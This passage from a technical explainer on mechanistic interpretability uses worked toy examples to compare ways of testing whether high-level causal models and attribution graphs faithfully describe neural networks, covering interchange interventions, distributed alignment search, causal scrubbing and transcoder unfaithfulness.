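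- On the other 10 sources, x1 is larger by some amount d. The network outputs the base's x2 + d and the switch model outputs the base's x1, so they agree only when the base's x1 is also larger by exactly d. There are 4 inputs with d = 1, 3 with d = 2, 2 with d = 3 and 1 with d = 4, which gives 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 pairs.

The total is 250 + 25 + 30 = 305 pairs out of 625, or 48.8%.

Some of the failures come from how S treats ties. If S is "yes" only when x1 is strictly larger, then D = 0 always means "no". The model then agrees with the network on every base for the five sources with equal inputs, which raises their matching pairs from 25 to 125 and the total to 405 (64.8%). The value map is now consistent, but it still merges D = 1 with D = 4, and the model fails on most swaps where the source's x1 is larger.

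Ordinary testing would never tell these models apart. In a post introducing the method, the Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task but imperfect IIA. When safety or fairness requires a network to follow a particular procedure, standard tests can fail to reveal that it doesn't.

### Three choices behind a score

Large networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It has the form

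S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)) )

To use it, researchers must choose a measure Sim of how similar the two results are, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that summarizes the results in one number. IIA is one set of choices, in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, S is the average, and P usually gives every base–source pair the same weight. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its other variables.

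Each choice can change the verdict on the switch model. If we replace Sim with the distance between the two outputs, the average over the same 625 pairs is about 1.29. If we also replace the average with the maximum, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019, the result is 8, which comes from the base (1, 5) and the source (5, 1), where the network outputs 9 and the switch model outputs 1.

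The input distribution matters at least as much. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy, and the switch model scores 100%. It also scores 100% on only inputs where x2 is larger, because D is then always 0, but 30% on only inputs where x1 is larger.

Researchers can also vary how often they swap. Asiaee describes tests that swap each high-level variable with some probability p, and argues that changing p changes the claim being tested. In our example, the switch model is always right when we don't swap and right 48.8% of the time when we do, so its score is 94.9% at p = 0.1 and 74.4% at p = 0.5. A published IIA of 95% means little unless we know what the researchers swapped, how often, and on which inputs.

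Geiger and colleagues accept this freedom. They argue that the right measure depends on the use, and that for safety reasons we might need a perfectly faithful account on only some inputs.

For a real language model, nobody can run every pair, so the score is estimated from a sample. Asiaee gives a formula for the number of runs needed when that number is fixed in advance. With 738 runs, we can be 95% confident that the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true value, but getting within 1 point takes about 18,400. These guarantees don't hold if researchers keep checking the score and stop when it looks good, so he also provides intervals that stay valid in that case. Even a precise estimate covers only the kind of pairs in the sample. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

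### Swapping directions instead of neurons

So far, the groups have consisted of whole neurons. But a network can spread one concept over several neurons, so a test that swaps whole neurons can reject a correct hypothesis.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a simple example. Their network takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

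h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. We test it by running the network on the base (0, 1) but replacing h1 with its value from the source (1, 1). The same swap gives the high-level model two true inputs, so it outputs "true". The network has h1 = 0.60 from the source and h2 = 0.94 from the base, which sum to 1.54, so it outputs "false".

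Swapping h1 fails on only this one of the 16 pairs, but that is enough to refute an exact abstraction. The hypothesis is nearly right, but it uses the wrong coordinates. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its first and second coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives the correct answer on every pair.

A distributed interchange intervention does this in general. Let h_b and h_s be the hidden vectors on the base and the source, and let R be a rotation. The new vector is

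h_new = R⁻¹( the part of R·h_b outside the chosen coordinates + the part of R·h_s inside them )

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation R by gradient descent. Researchers choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each high-level variable, then adjust R so that the network's output after each swap matches the high-level model's output as closely as possible. The network and the high-level model stay fixed. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to use, which makes the search practical for larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies it to Alpaca, a language model.

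The DAS team trained a small network on the same task as the shape network, deciding whether (w = x) = (y = z), where each letter stands for a random vector. They tested three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. The first has "w = x" and "y = z" as middle variables, the second has only "w = x", and the third has only the identity of w, leaving the final step to compute everything else. With the two equality variables, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment to whole groups of neurons from an exhaustive search reached 0.60. With the identity of w, DAS never exceeded 0.55, where guessing gives about 0.50. The team reports the best of three runs, on the same data they used to fit the rotation, so the perfect score is somewhat inflated. But the gap between these two hypotheses is large, and fitting the rotation raised the IIA for the identity of w only slightly above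 chance.

Even an IIA of 1.00 can leave doubt about what a variable represents. The team also applied DAS to BERT on the word-relation task from the 2020 study. They found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, and swaps there matched the high-level model perfectly. But they also found smaller subspaces inside it that held the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not their relation. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

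Because DAS is a search, it can also find structure that training didn't put there. In a test on random networks that had learned nothing and answered correctly only half the time, DAS couldn't raise the IIA when the networks were small. But the IIA rose as the hidden layer became much wider than the 16-dimensional input. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence when DAS searches a very wide layer than when it searches a narrow one.

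A rotation also gives at most as many separate coordinates as the layer has dimensions, and superposition involves more concepts than that. Englberger and Dhami consider a network that stores three concepts as directions in a two-dimensional space. The directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one concept also disturbs the others, and non-overlapping groups can't describe the arrangement. Their framework loosens the definition of causal abstraction to allow this arrangement. Geiger and colleagues instead treat a sparse autoencoder as a translation into a new set of variables. The translation would be exact if the autoencoder reconstructed every activation perfectly, but this never happens in practice, so they count autoencoders as approximate.

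### Ablation and causal scrubbing

Many interpretability experiments are simpler than an interchange intervention. In an ablation, researchers remove part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and check whether performance drops. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations generally suit claims about which components matter, not claims about what information they process.

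The maximum network shows why. If we set D to zero, the network outputs x2 on all 25 inputs, which is wrong on the 10 where x1 is larger, so D matters. But the positive-part model with P = 0 and the switch model with S at "no" also output x2 on every input. Both models fit the experiment perfectly, so we can't tell from it which is right.

Setting D to its average is worse. The average over the 25 inputs is 0.8, a value D never takes, so the network outputs numbers like 3.8 and is never right. In the post *Causal Scrubbing*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objects that zero and mean ablations push a model into states it doesn't normally reach, with unpredictable effects. It recommends replacing a part's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input, which is a realistic value but carries no information about the current input.

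Causal scrubbing uses these replacements to test a complete hypothesis. The hypothesis consists of a high-level model and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activation. If the hypothesis assigns a variable to a part, the replacement comes from a random input on which that variable has the same value. If the hypothesis treats the part as unimportant, the replacement can come from any input. A single run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not hurt the network's performance.

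Chan and colleagues at Redwood tried this on a two-layer model with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. Their first, simple hypothesis about how these heads work recovered only 35% of the model's performance. They then allowed information to flow through more paths, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and recovered 86%. On a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, one set of claims about its attention heads recovered 88% and another 84%, but the two together recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. One of the developers later wrote that the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that it led the team to abandon that line of research within months.

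The switch model also fails under scrubbing. When the base has x1 < x2, every permitted replacement has D = 0, so the network's output stays correct. When the base has x1 ≥ x2, the replacement can be any of the 15 inputs with x1 ≥ x2, and the output is correct only if the replacement has the same D. Overall, the scrubbed network is correct 54.7% of the time.

But as Geiger and colleagues point out, scrubbing uses the high-level model to choose the replacements and intervenes only on the network. A hybrid model could have the correct middle variable, P, but the wrong final rule, outputting x1 if P is positive and x2 otherwise.

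| Test | Positive-part model | Switch model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Setting D to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Causal scrubbing | 100% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Interchange interventions | 100% | 48.8% | 64.8% |

Scrubbing replaces D only with values from inputs where P is the same, so D never changes and the network is always right. Scrubbing therefore doesn't test the hybrid's false final rule. An interchange intervention puts a different P into both models and compares their outputs. With the base (4, 1) and a source where P is 1, the network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 and the hybrid outputs 4.

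Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the full hypothesis. It checks whether the network treats two inputs alike when they are equivalent under the hypothesis, so it can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Redwood's post also notes that scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Interchange interventions on the same data can't either, because the two features have the same value on every source input, so hypotheses based on either feature predict the same result for every swap.

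## Can a graph made for one prompt be a causal abstraction at all?

Causal abstraction is a relation between two models, so the answer depends on which model an attribution graph is supposed to abstract. A graph almost automatically abstracts the local replacement model, and it trivially abstracts the underlying transformer on the graph's own prompt. The graph would tell us much about the transformer only if it also abstracted it across a family of prompts, and the way researchers build graphs doesn't guarantee that.

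### The local replacement model

We can read an attribution graph as a small causal model, with its nodes as the variables and its weighted arrows as the rules. The alignment then simply matches each node to the same feature, at the same token position, in the local replacement model, and the value maps leave the values unchanged.

Under this alignment, the commuting condition holds for every intervention that keeps all features on the same side of their thresholds. The graph and the local replacement model consist of the same equations for these interventions, so we get the same result whether we intervene or translate first. For the maximum network's graph at (5, 3), this covers every input where x1 is at least as large as x2.

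This applies to the full graph, but researchers usually publish a pruned one. Pruning discards the removed nodes' contributions, whereas an exact abstraction would pass them on to the remaining nodes. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default settings keep 55 nodes, which account for about 70% of the input to the nodes that matter most, and a looser setting keeps 236, which account for 87%. A pruned graph is therefore only an approximate abstraction of the local replacement model.

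Both models in this comparison come from the same transcoder, so the condition would hold even if that transcoder described the transformer badly.

### The underlying model on one prompt

If we test the graph against the underlying model only on the graph's own prompt, the base and source must be the same input, so IIA is ordinary accuracy. The error nodes make up any difference between the graph's output and the model's on this prompt, so the IIA is 100%.

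A useless graph would score just as well. Suppose we replace D with a transcoder that always outputs 0. At (5, 3) the real neuron outputs 2, so an error node supplies the missing 2. The graph has an edge of 3 from x2 and an edge of 2 from the error node, which add up to the correct output of 5. It has no path from x1, although x1 alone determines the real network's output here.

The claim is harder to satisfy if we also allow interventions that change something, such as suppressing a feature, because the model might then respond differently from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments check for this, but they hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they compare the graph with a version of the model that can't change where it attends.

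Like ablations, large perturbations can push a network into states that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues add that steering can work even through a hidden vector that has the same value on every input, which the network can't be using to tell inputs apart. They argue that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network but will not uncover how it reasons. Interchange interventions swap in values that the network produces on other inputs, so they require more than the one prompt.

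### Scoring one graph on 625 pairs

An abstraction over a family of prompts has to hold when we swap values between them. As an example, we score the graph for (5, 3) on the same 625 base–source pairs as before. We freeze D's gate open, as it is at (5, 3), so the graph's rules are D = x1 − x2 and output = x2 + D.

For each pair, we run the network and the graph on the source, copy D into the base run, and compare the outputs. On the 15 sources where x1 ≥ x2, the graph computes D correctly, so the outputs match on all 25 bases, which gives 15 × 25 = 375 matching pairs. On the other 10 sources, the real neuron outputs 0 but the graph's D is negative. With the base (2, 4) and the source (1, 4), for example, the network outputs 4 + 0 = 4 and the graph outputs 4 − 3 = 1. The outputs never match on these sources, so the IIA is 375/625, or 60%.

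Now suppose we give the graph the value that D takes in the network on the source, instead of making it compute D. The graph and the network then both output the base's x2 plus this value, so they agree on all 625 pairs.

The two scores differ because they test different arrows. The arrows from x2 and D to the output have a weight of 1 on every input, so starting from the true D always gives the true output. The arrows into D are right only when the neuron is on, and supplying D ourselves leaves them untested. A proper interchange intervention does test them, because it uses the graph's own rule to compute the source's D.

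Some experiments on real graphs have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues say that when they change a feature and measure one it feeds directly, the graph's edge is "nearly forced to be confirmed". With attention frozen, the edge and the experiment both depend on the same decoder and encoder vectors. The researchers regard the indirect effects as the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, but C's response could show that the graph is wrong.

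If we restore D's threshold, the graph becomes the positive-part model and scores 625 out of 625 without help. But this works only because D happened to be active at (5, 3). The graph at (2, 5) has no D, so we can't run the test on it.

### How much graphs for related prompts share

We might trust one graph for a whole family of similar prompts if their graphs were nearly the same, but research on circuits found by other methods suggests that they often differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for different sentence templates that pose the same task. The circuits overlapped so little that the paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits.

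*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more agreement. It traced how two models rate text on qualities such as grammatical acceptability, before and after rewording the instructions. The old and new circuits always shared more than 45% of the components that appeared in either, though the connections between those components shifted. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several 500-edge circuits for a single query with a circuit averaged over 1,000 queries, and 66 edges appeared in all of them.

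Partial overlap means that we can't apply a graph to a new prompt without checking it. The maximum network's graphs showed that partial overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism changes from prompt to prompt.

A graph also depends on the output that researchers trace back from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs back from a linear probe instead of the next token. A linear probe is a direction in the model's activations that indicates a concept. Their ablations indicated that the two kinds of graph capture functionally distinct mechanisms.

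One response is to pool the graphs of many prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed and varies the phrasing. For each phrasing, it sums each feature's scores over all token positions. It discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, then averages the scores of the rest. The resulting ranking of recurring features is useful for finding candidates, but it has no rules for computing one feature from another, so we can't test it with interchange interventions.

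### What stands in the way, and what would remove it

The error nodes are the most direct obstacle, because they store what the transcoder missed on one particular prompt. Suppose a transcoder captures only 90% of D. At (5, 3) it writes 1.8, and the error node adds 0.2. When we swap in D from other sources, the graph outputs x2 + 0.9D + 0.2, which equals the network's x2 + D only when D is 2. That happens for 3 of the 25 sources, so the IIA is 12%, even with a live gate. However, the graph is never wrong by more than 0.2, so the IIA returns to 100% if we round the outputs to whole numbers before comparing them. Comparing only the most likely next token has a similar effect for language models, so small errors may do no harm.

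Recomputing the errors on every run would also remove the mismatch, but we would have to run the real MLPs inside the high-level model, which would then no longer explain anything. We need a replacement model that works without corrections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates reconstruction, how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, from replacement, how well the whole substitute model reproduces the original's predictions. In its comparison, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than some neuron-based alternatives, but every neuron-based alternative was substantially better at replacement. It also argues that perturbing the replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original.

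Frozen attention is harder to deal with. A pattern recorded on an eight-token prompt has the wrong shape for a nine-token prompt, and the model may attend to different places even on prompts of equal length. To cover such prompts, the high-level model needs rules for computing attention. Attention scores depend on pairs of features, so a hundred or so active features per position would give about 10,000 pairs for each head and pair of positions. A simpler option is to restrict the family to prompts on which the attention patterns barely change. Freezing attention then becomes an assumption we can check, but the abstraction can't explain why the model attends where it does.

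To deal with inactive features, we could include every feature that is active on any prompt in the family. Ameisen and colleagues did something close to this for addition. They ran the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. They connected these features with virtual weights, the part of each connection that doesn't depend on the prompt. Most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds features for sums that end in 5.

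This is the closest their paper comes to describing a whole family of prompts. But virtual weights omit every path through attention. Outside a narrow domain, they also have interference, meaning strong connections between features that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how strongly the two features fire together. The weighting works badly for suppression, because a feature that always suppresses another never fires alongside it.

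Supernodes have the same problem as total cholesterol. Suppose a supernode contains features f and g, and one unit of f raises a later feature by 2 while one unit of g raises it by 1. A total activation of 3 could raise the later feature by anything from 3 to 6. The total is a valid variable only if every member has the same effect per unit on everything downstream. Otherwise we have to keep the members separate or group them differently.

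A further difficulty is that the groups are made for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say 'during'" supernode would therefore need different features on different prompts, and some rule for choosing them. People usually choose them by judgement. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for instance, human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

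More recent work automates parts of this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) forms supernodes by clustering, to save human labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to annotate the graphs. In a trial on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, another model rated the annotated graphs and picked ten for manual review, and two of those were interesting. Automation makes a grouping repeatable, so researchers can apply it to new prompts, but they would still have to show that the members of each group have the same effect.

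Cross-layer features are an obstacle for a different reason. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a separate part of the network. But in a cross-layer transcoder, features from all of the first ten layers can contribute to the output of the tenth MLP layer, which is a single vector, so no part of the transformer belongs to just one of these features.

An experiment may alter a feature in layer 1 that writes to layers 2 and 3. If the real layer 2 helps cause the activity in layer 3, adding the feature's contribution at both layers counts part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a range of layers. But they have to choose the range, and the fixed outputs suppress knock-on effects within it.

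Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph skips this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the exchange also happens in the underlying model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful. Per-layer transcoders, or the neurons themselves, avoid the overlap between layers, but they make graphs harder to read. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

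The last obstacle is that we can't invert a dictionary exactly, which is why Geiger and colleagues count sparse autoencoders as only approximate transformations. Perfect reconstruction wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose we encode a single number v with two features, f1 = ReLU(v) and f2 = ReLU(−v), and decode it as f1 − f2, which recovers every v exactly. If we combine f1 = 3 from a run where v is 3 with f2 = 1 from a run where v is −1, the decoder gives 2. But encoding 2 gives f1 = 2 and f2 = 0, so the network doesn't hold the feature values we tried to set.

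If we swap both features together, the problem goes away, because some input produces that pair of values. Rotations and neurons don't have the problem, because we can set their coordinates independently. With a sparse dictionary, researchers have to check which combinations of features the network can hold, or measure how much the mismatch matters.

### The comparison with LIME

LIME, a method from 2016, has a similar limitation. It explains one prediction of an opaque model by fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to the opaque model's outputs on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's fidelity measure is a special case of approximate abstraction in which the only interventions are changes to the input within a chosen neighbourhood, and the score is the average distance between the two models' outputs.

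They nevertheless deny that LIME reveals anything meaningful about the causal structure between input and output, because no part of the simple model corresponds to anything inside the opaque one. LIME gives two models with the same behaviour the same explanation, whatever their internal structure, and its proponents even present this as an advantage.

Attribution graphs can distinguish some networks that LIME can't. Section 3's three-neuron network also computes the maximum, but from two differences and a sum. Near (5, 3), LIME would fit "output = x1" to both this network and our usual one without any error, but their attribution graphs differ. In our usual network, the output of 5 comes from x2, which contributes 3, and D, which contributes 2. In the three-neuron network, a difference neuron contributes 1 and the sum neuron contributes 4.

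The criticism still applies inside each MLP, however. A transcoder learns from a layer's inputs and outputs, much as LIME learns from a whole model's. If two MLPs had different neurons but computed the same function, the same transcoder would fit both. The graph therefore reflects what passes between layers much more than how each MLP computes its output.

LIME is also stronger on one point, because its users fit and score the simple model on a neighbourhood of inputs. An attribution graph is guaranteed to match the underlying model on only one input, and the standard method doesn't adjust the graph to fit the model's responses to nearby inputs.

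### Abstraction over a stated set of inputs

The claim that a high-level model abstracts the network is trivial for a single prompt and usually false for all prompts. We can instead make the claim for a particular set of inputs.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from the problem that if 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the hypothesis might be mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test what each layer represented. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum or a separate number was partly right, and they concluded that the network was in different states for different inputs.

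They therefore divide the inputs among several high-level models. Any inputs left over go to a trivial model, which is always faithful because it specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model, and its faithfulness is its IIA. Increasing strength tends to reduce faithfulness, because a hypothesis that covers more inputs has more chances to fail.

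A second task, evaluating short logical formulas, had only 64 possible inputs. At 100% faithfulness, single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, single hypotheses covered all of them. Each model's score includes only swaps between inputs assigned to that model, so a perfect score doesn't measure the effect of swapping values between groups.

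On this scale, a graph that we trust only on its own prompt has almost no strength. The frozen graph at (5, 3) has a strength of 60% at 100% faithfulness, because it is an exact abstraction of the maximum network on the 15 inputs where x1 is at least as large as x2. The graph at (2, 5) would always be right on the other 10 inputs, but it has no intermediate variable, so by this measure it is a trivial model and adds no strength.

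Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to find such sets. They draw a graph whose points are inputs, and they join two inputs with a line if swapping the chosen variable between them, in both directions, gives the results that the high-level model predicts. A hypothesis is exactly valid on a set of inputs if every pair in the set is joined, which makes the set a clique. Finding the largest clique is generally intractable, so they search greedily and accept sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. For the frozen graph at (5, 3), the 15 inputs form a clique and the other 10 have no lines.

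The sets can also show what a hypothesis is missing. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small to evaluate "(A and B) or C". DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But the hypothesis worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, which made the answer the same as C. The location tracked C, so it looked like the full answer on those inputs, much as the graph at (5, 3) looks like a copy of x1. They recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

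They also tried a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten short statements, such as who filled which container with which drink, and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were joined. The valid set consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed in the middle of the list.

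They then trained classifiers to predict whether a new input belongs to the valid set, because the set is of little use if it covers only inputs already tested. A classifier that used the statement's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse-autoencoder features from inside the model selected inputs with an IIA of 98%.

But a model can score highly within a set and still be wrong. Take the switch model, where S is "yes" only when x1 is strictly larger. Its largest valid set contains the 15 inputs where D is 0. The other inputs form four smaller sets, one for each remaining value of D. The model scores 100% within all five sets, although it is wrong about D. Every swap within a set replaces D with an equal value, so the test only measures ordinary accuracy.

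Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B when they looked for a subspace that held the language spoken in a city. The best subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%. The valid sets mostly grouped cities by language. English-speaking cities formed one set and Spanish-speaking cities another, with IIAs of around 98%, but swaps between languages failed. A valid set is therefore good evidence only if the high-level variable takes different values within it. The set from the list task passes this check because it covers four positions. So does the set for the frozen graph at (5, 3), where D ranges from 0 to 4.

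Researchers could apply the same procedure to attribution graphs by publishing each graph with a rule for which prompts it covers and reporting the IIA for swaps between those prompts. The simplest rule would include every prompt with the same active features. The search for a "during" feature suggests that this set would often be tiny, so researchers would probably need supernodes with a consistent rule for membership. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they warn that large valid sets may be hard to find when several variables interact and their errors add up. This could be a problem for attribution graphs, since even a heavily pruned one has dozens of nodes.

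## Can a graph match every activation and still show the wrong mechanism?

An attribution graph can show the wrong mechanism for the prompt researchers built it from, even if every activation in it matches the model's. The match only covers the activations on that prompt. A causal abstraction must also correctly predict what happens when those activations change.

### Equal values, different slopes

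Suppose the underlying model and its replacement each turn one number into another:

Underlying model: y = 2x
Replacement: y = x + 3

At x = 3, the underlying model and the replacement both output 6. If we raise x by 0.1, the underlying model's output rises by 0.2 and the replacement's by 0.1. The ratio is still two to one for smaller changes, because the underlying model's slope is always twice the replacement's.

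A graph made at x = 3 would split the output of 6 into 3 from x and 3 from a constant. But the underlying model has no constant, so the whole 6 comes from x. In a real graph, an error node can supply the constant, so matching the activations on the prompt is no evidence that the slopes are right. Predictions based on an edge can therefore be wrong about the effect of even the smallest change in the underlying model.

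The same thing can happen without error nodes. Suppose a transcoder replaces the maximum network's neuron D with D′ = ReLU(x1 − 3). At (5, 3), D and D′ both equal 2 and both networks output 5, so the graph is complete and every activation in it is correct. But the graph has no arrow from x2 to D′. If x2 rises from 3 to 4, the graph gives 4 + 2 = 6, while the real network still gives 5.

An interchange intervention on D exposes the error. If the base is (5, 3) and the source is (5, 4), then D is 1 and D′ is 2 on the source, so after the swap the network outputs 3 + 1 = 4 and the graph outputs 5. The IIA is 56% over the same 625 pairs as before, but 100% if we use only sources where x2 is 3.

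This transcoder has no error on inputs where x2 is 3, so training on such inputs couldn't rule it out. A function's values determine its slopes at a point only if the data vary in every direction around that point, and text may vary a model's activations in only some directions. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with zero training error might still have learned a different function. They hope to limit the problem by training on varied text and by requiring a match at every layer instead of only at the output.

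### A transcoder that memorizes what the network doesn't

Training can also push a transcoder towards the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes absolute values. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims, but anyone can check the basic effect by hand.

The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

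y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each x_i is usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then replaces a fixed share of the examples with one repeated input, p, which is 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an additional feature:

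F(x) = ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are learned numbers. The feature detects p and, when active, adds F times p to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The transcoder still has features for the three separate inputs, but it has rotated them so that they stay off when the input is p.

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, F is 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If we lower x1 to 0.9, the network's outputs are (0.9, 1, 1). But F falls to 0.9 and scales all of p, so the transcoder's outputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for p would show all three inputs feeding F and F feeding all three outputs, while in the network each input affects only its own output.

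The sparsity penalty favors adding F, because the transcoder needs three active features to handle p without F and only one with it. F therefore lowers the average penalty by two features' worth times the share of examples that are p. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form.

Language models do memorize some passages, and for those a datapoint feature would be correct. So if a graph contains a feature that fires on one particular passage, we can't tell from the graph alone whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

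We can test for the error by taking p as the base and copying in only x1 from a source where x1 = 0.9. This changes one output in the network and three in the graph. A larger swap, such as x1 = 0, produces a larger mismatch with the graph, but it might not reveal the error in the full transcoder, because features that were off on p can switch on and correct the output.

### Matching the slopes

As a remedy, Olah proposes training on slopes as well as values. A layer's slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entries give how much each output changes per unit change in each input. On p, the network's Jacobian for the first three places has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian, with λ = 1, has 1s in all nine entries.

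The remedy adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would be expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This is proportional to the full difference when averaged over many random vectors. The penalty removed the datapoint feature from the toy transcoder, but the features for the three separate inputs stayed slightly rotated.

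Olah gives two reasons for caution about larger models. First, a transcoder can exploit the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they change the slopes a lot. Second, a perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active concept and nine small ones that a good transcoder would leave out because they are side effects of superposition.

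Sparsity also limits the match. Each active feature adds one term to the Jacobian, its decoder vector times its encoder vector, so the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. A single feature on p can't reproduce three independent slopes. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out this limit in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* and propose replacing features with sparsely active linear maps, each of which can carry many slopes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because of superposition, we can't attribute all of that gap to wrong mechanisms.

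### A two-step computation in one step

Olah also notes that a transcoder can stray only so far from the model's real mechanism, because it replaces one nonlinear step at a time and has to reproduce the real contents of the residual stream after each step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same data in memory after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm.

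This constraint is looser for a cross-layer transcoder, which still has to reproduce every MLP's output but can compute a late layer's output from an early layer's input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, shows how this freedom can lead to unfaithful circuits.

The team built a two-layer network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

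e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

For example, e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know exactly what the network computes and where.

The team then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, using about two active features per input. It used only eight features in total, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

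We can write a shortcut of this kind by hand. The feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other true combinations, and the four together add up to i on every input. A graph built from these features has arrows from a, b, c and d to the answer and none from e, f, g and h, although the network computes the answer only from those four.

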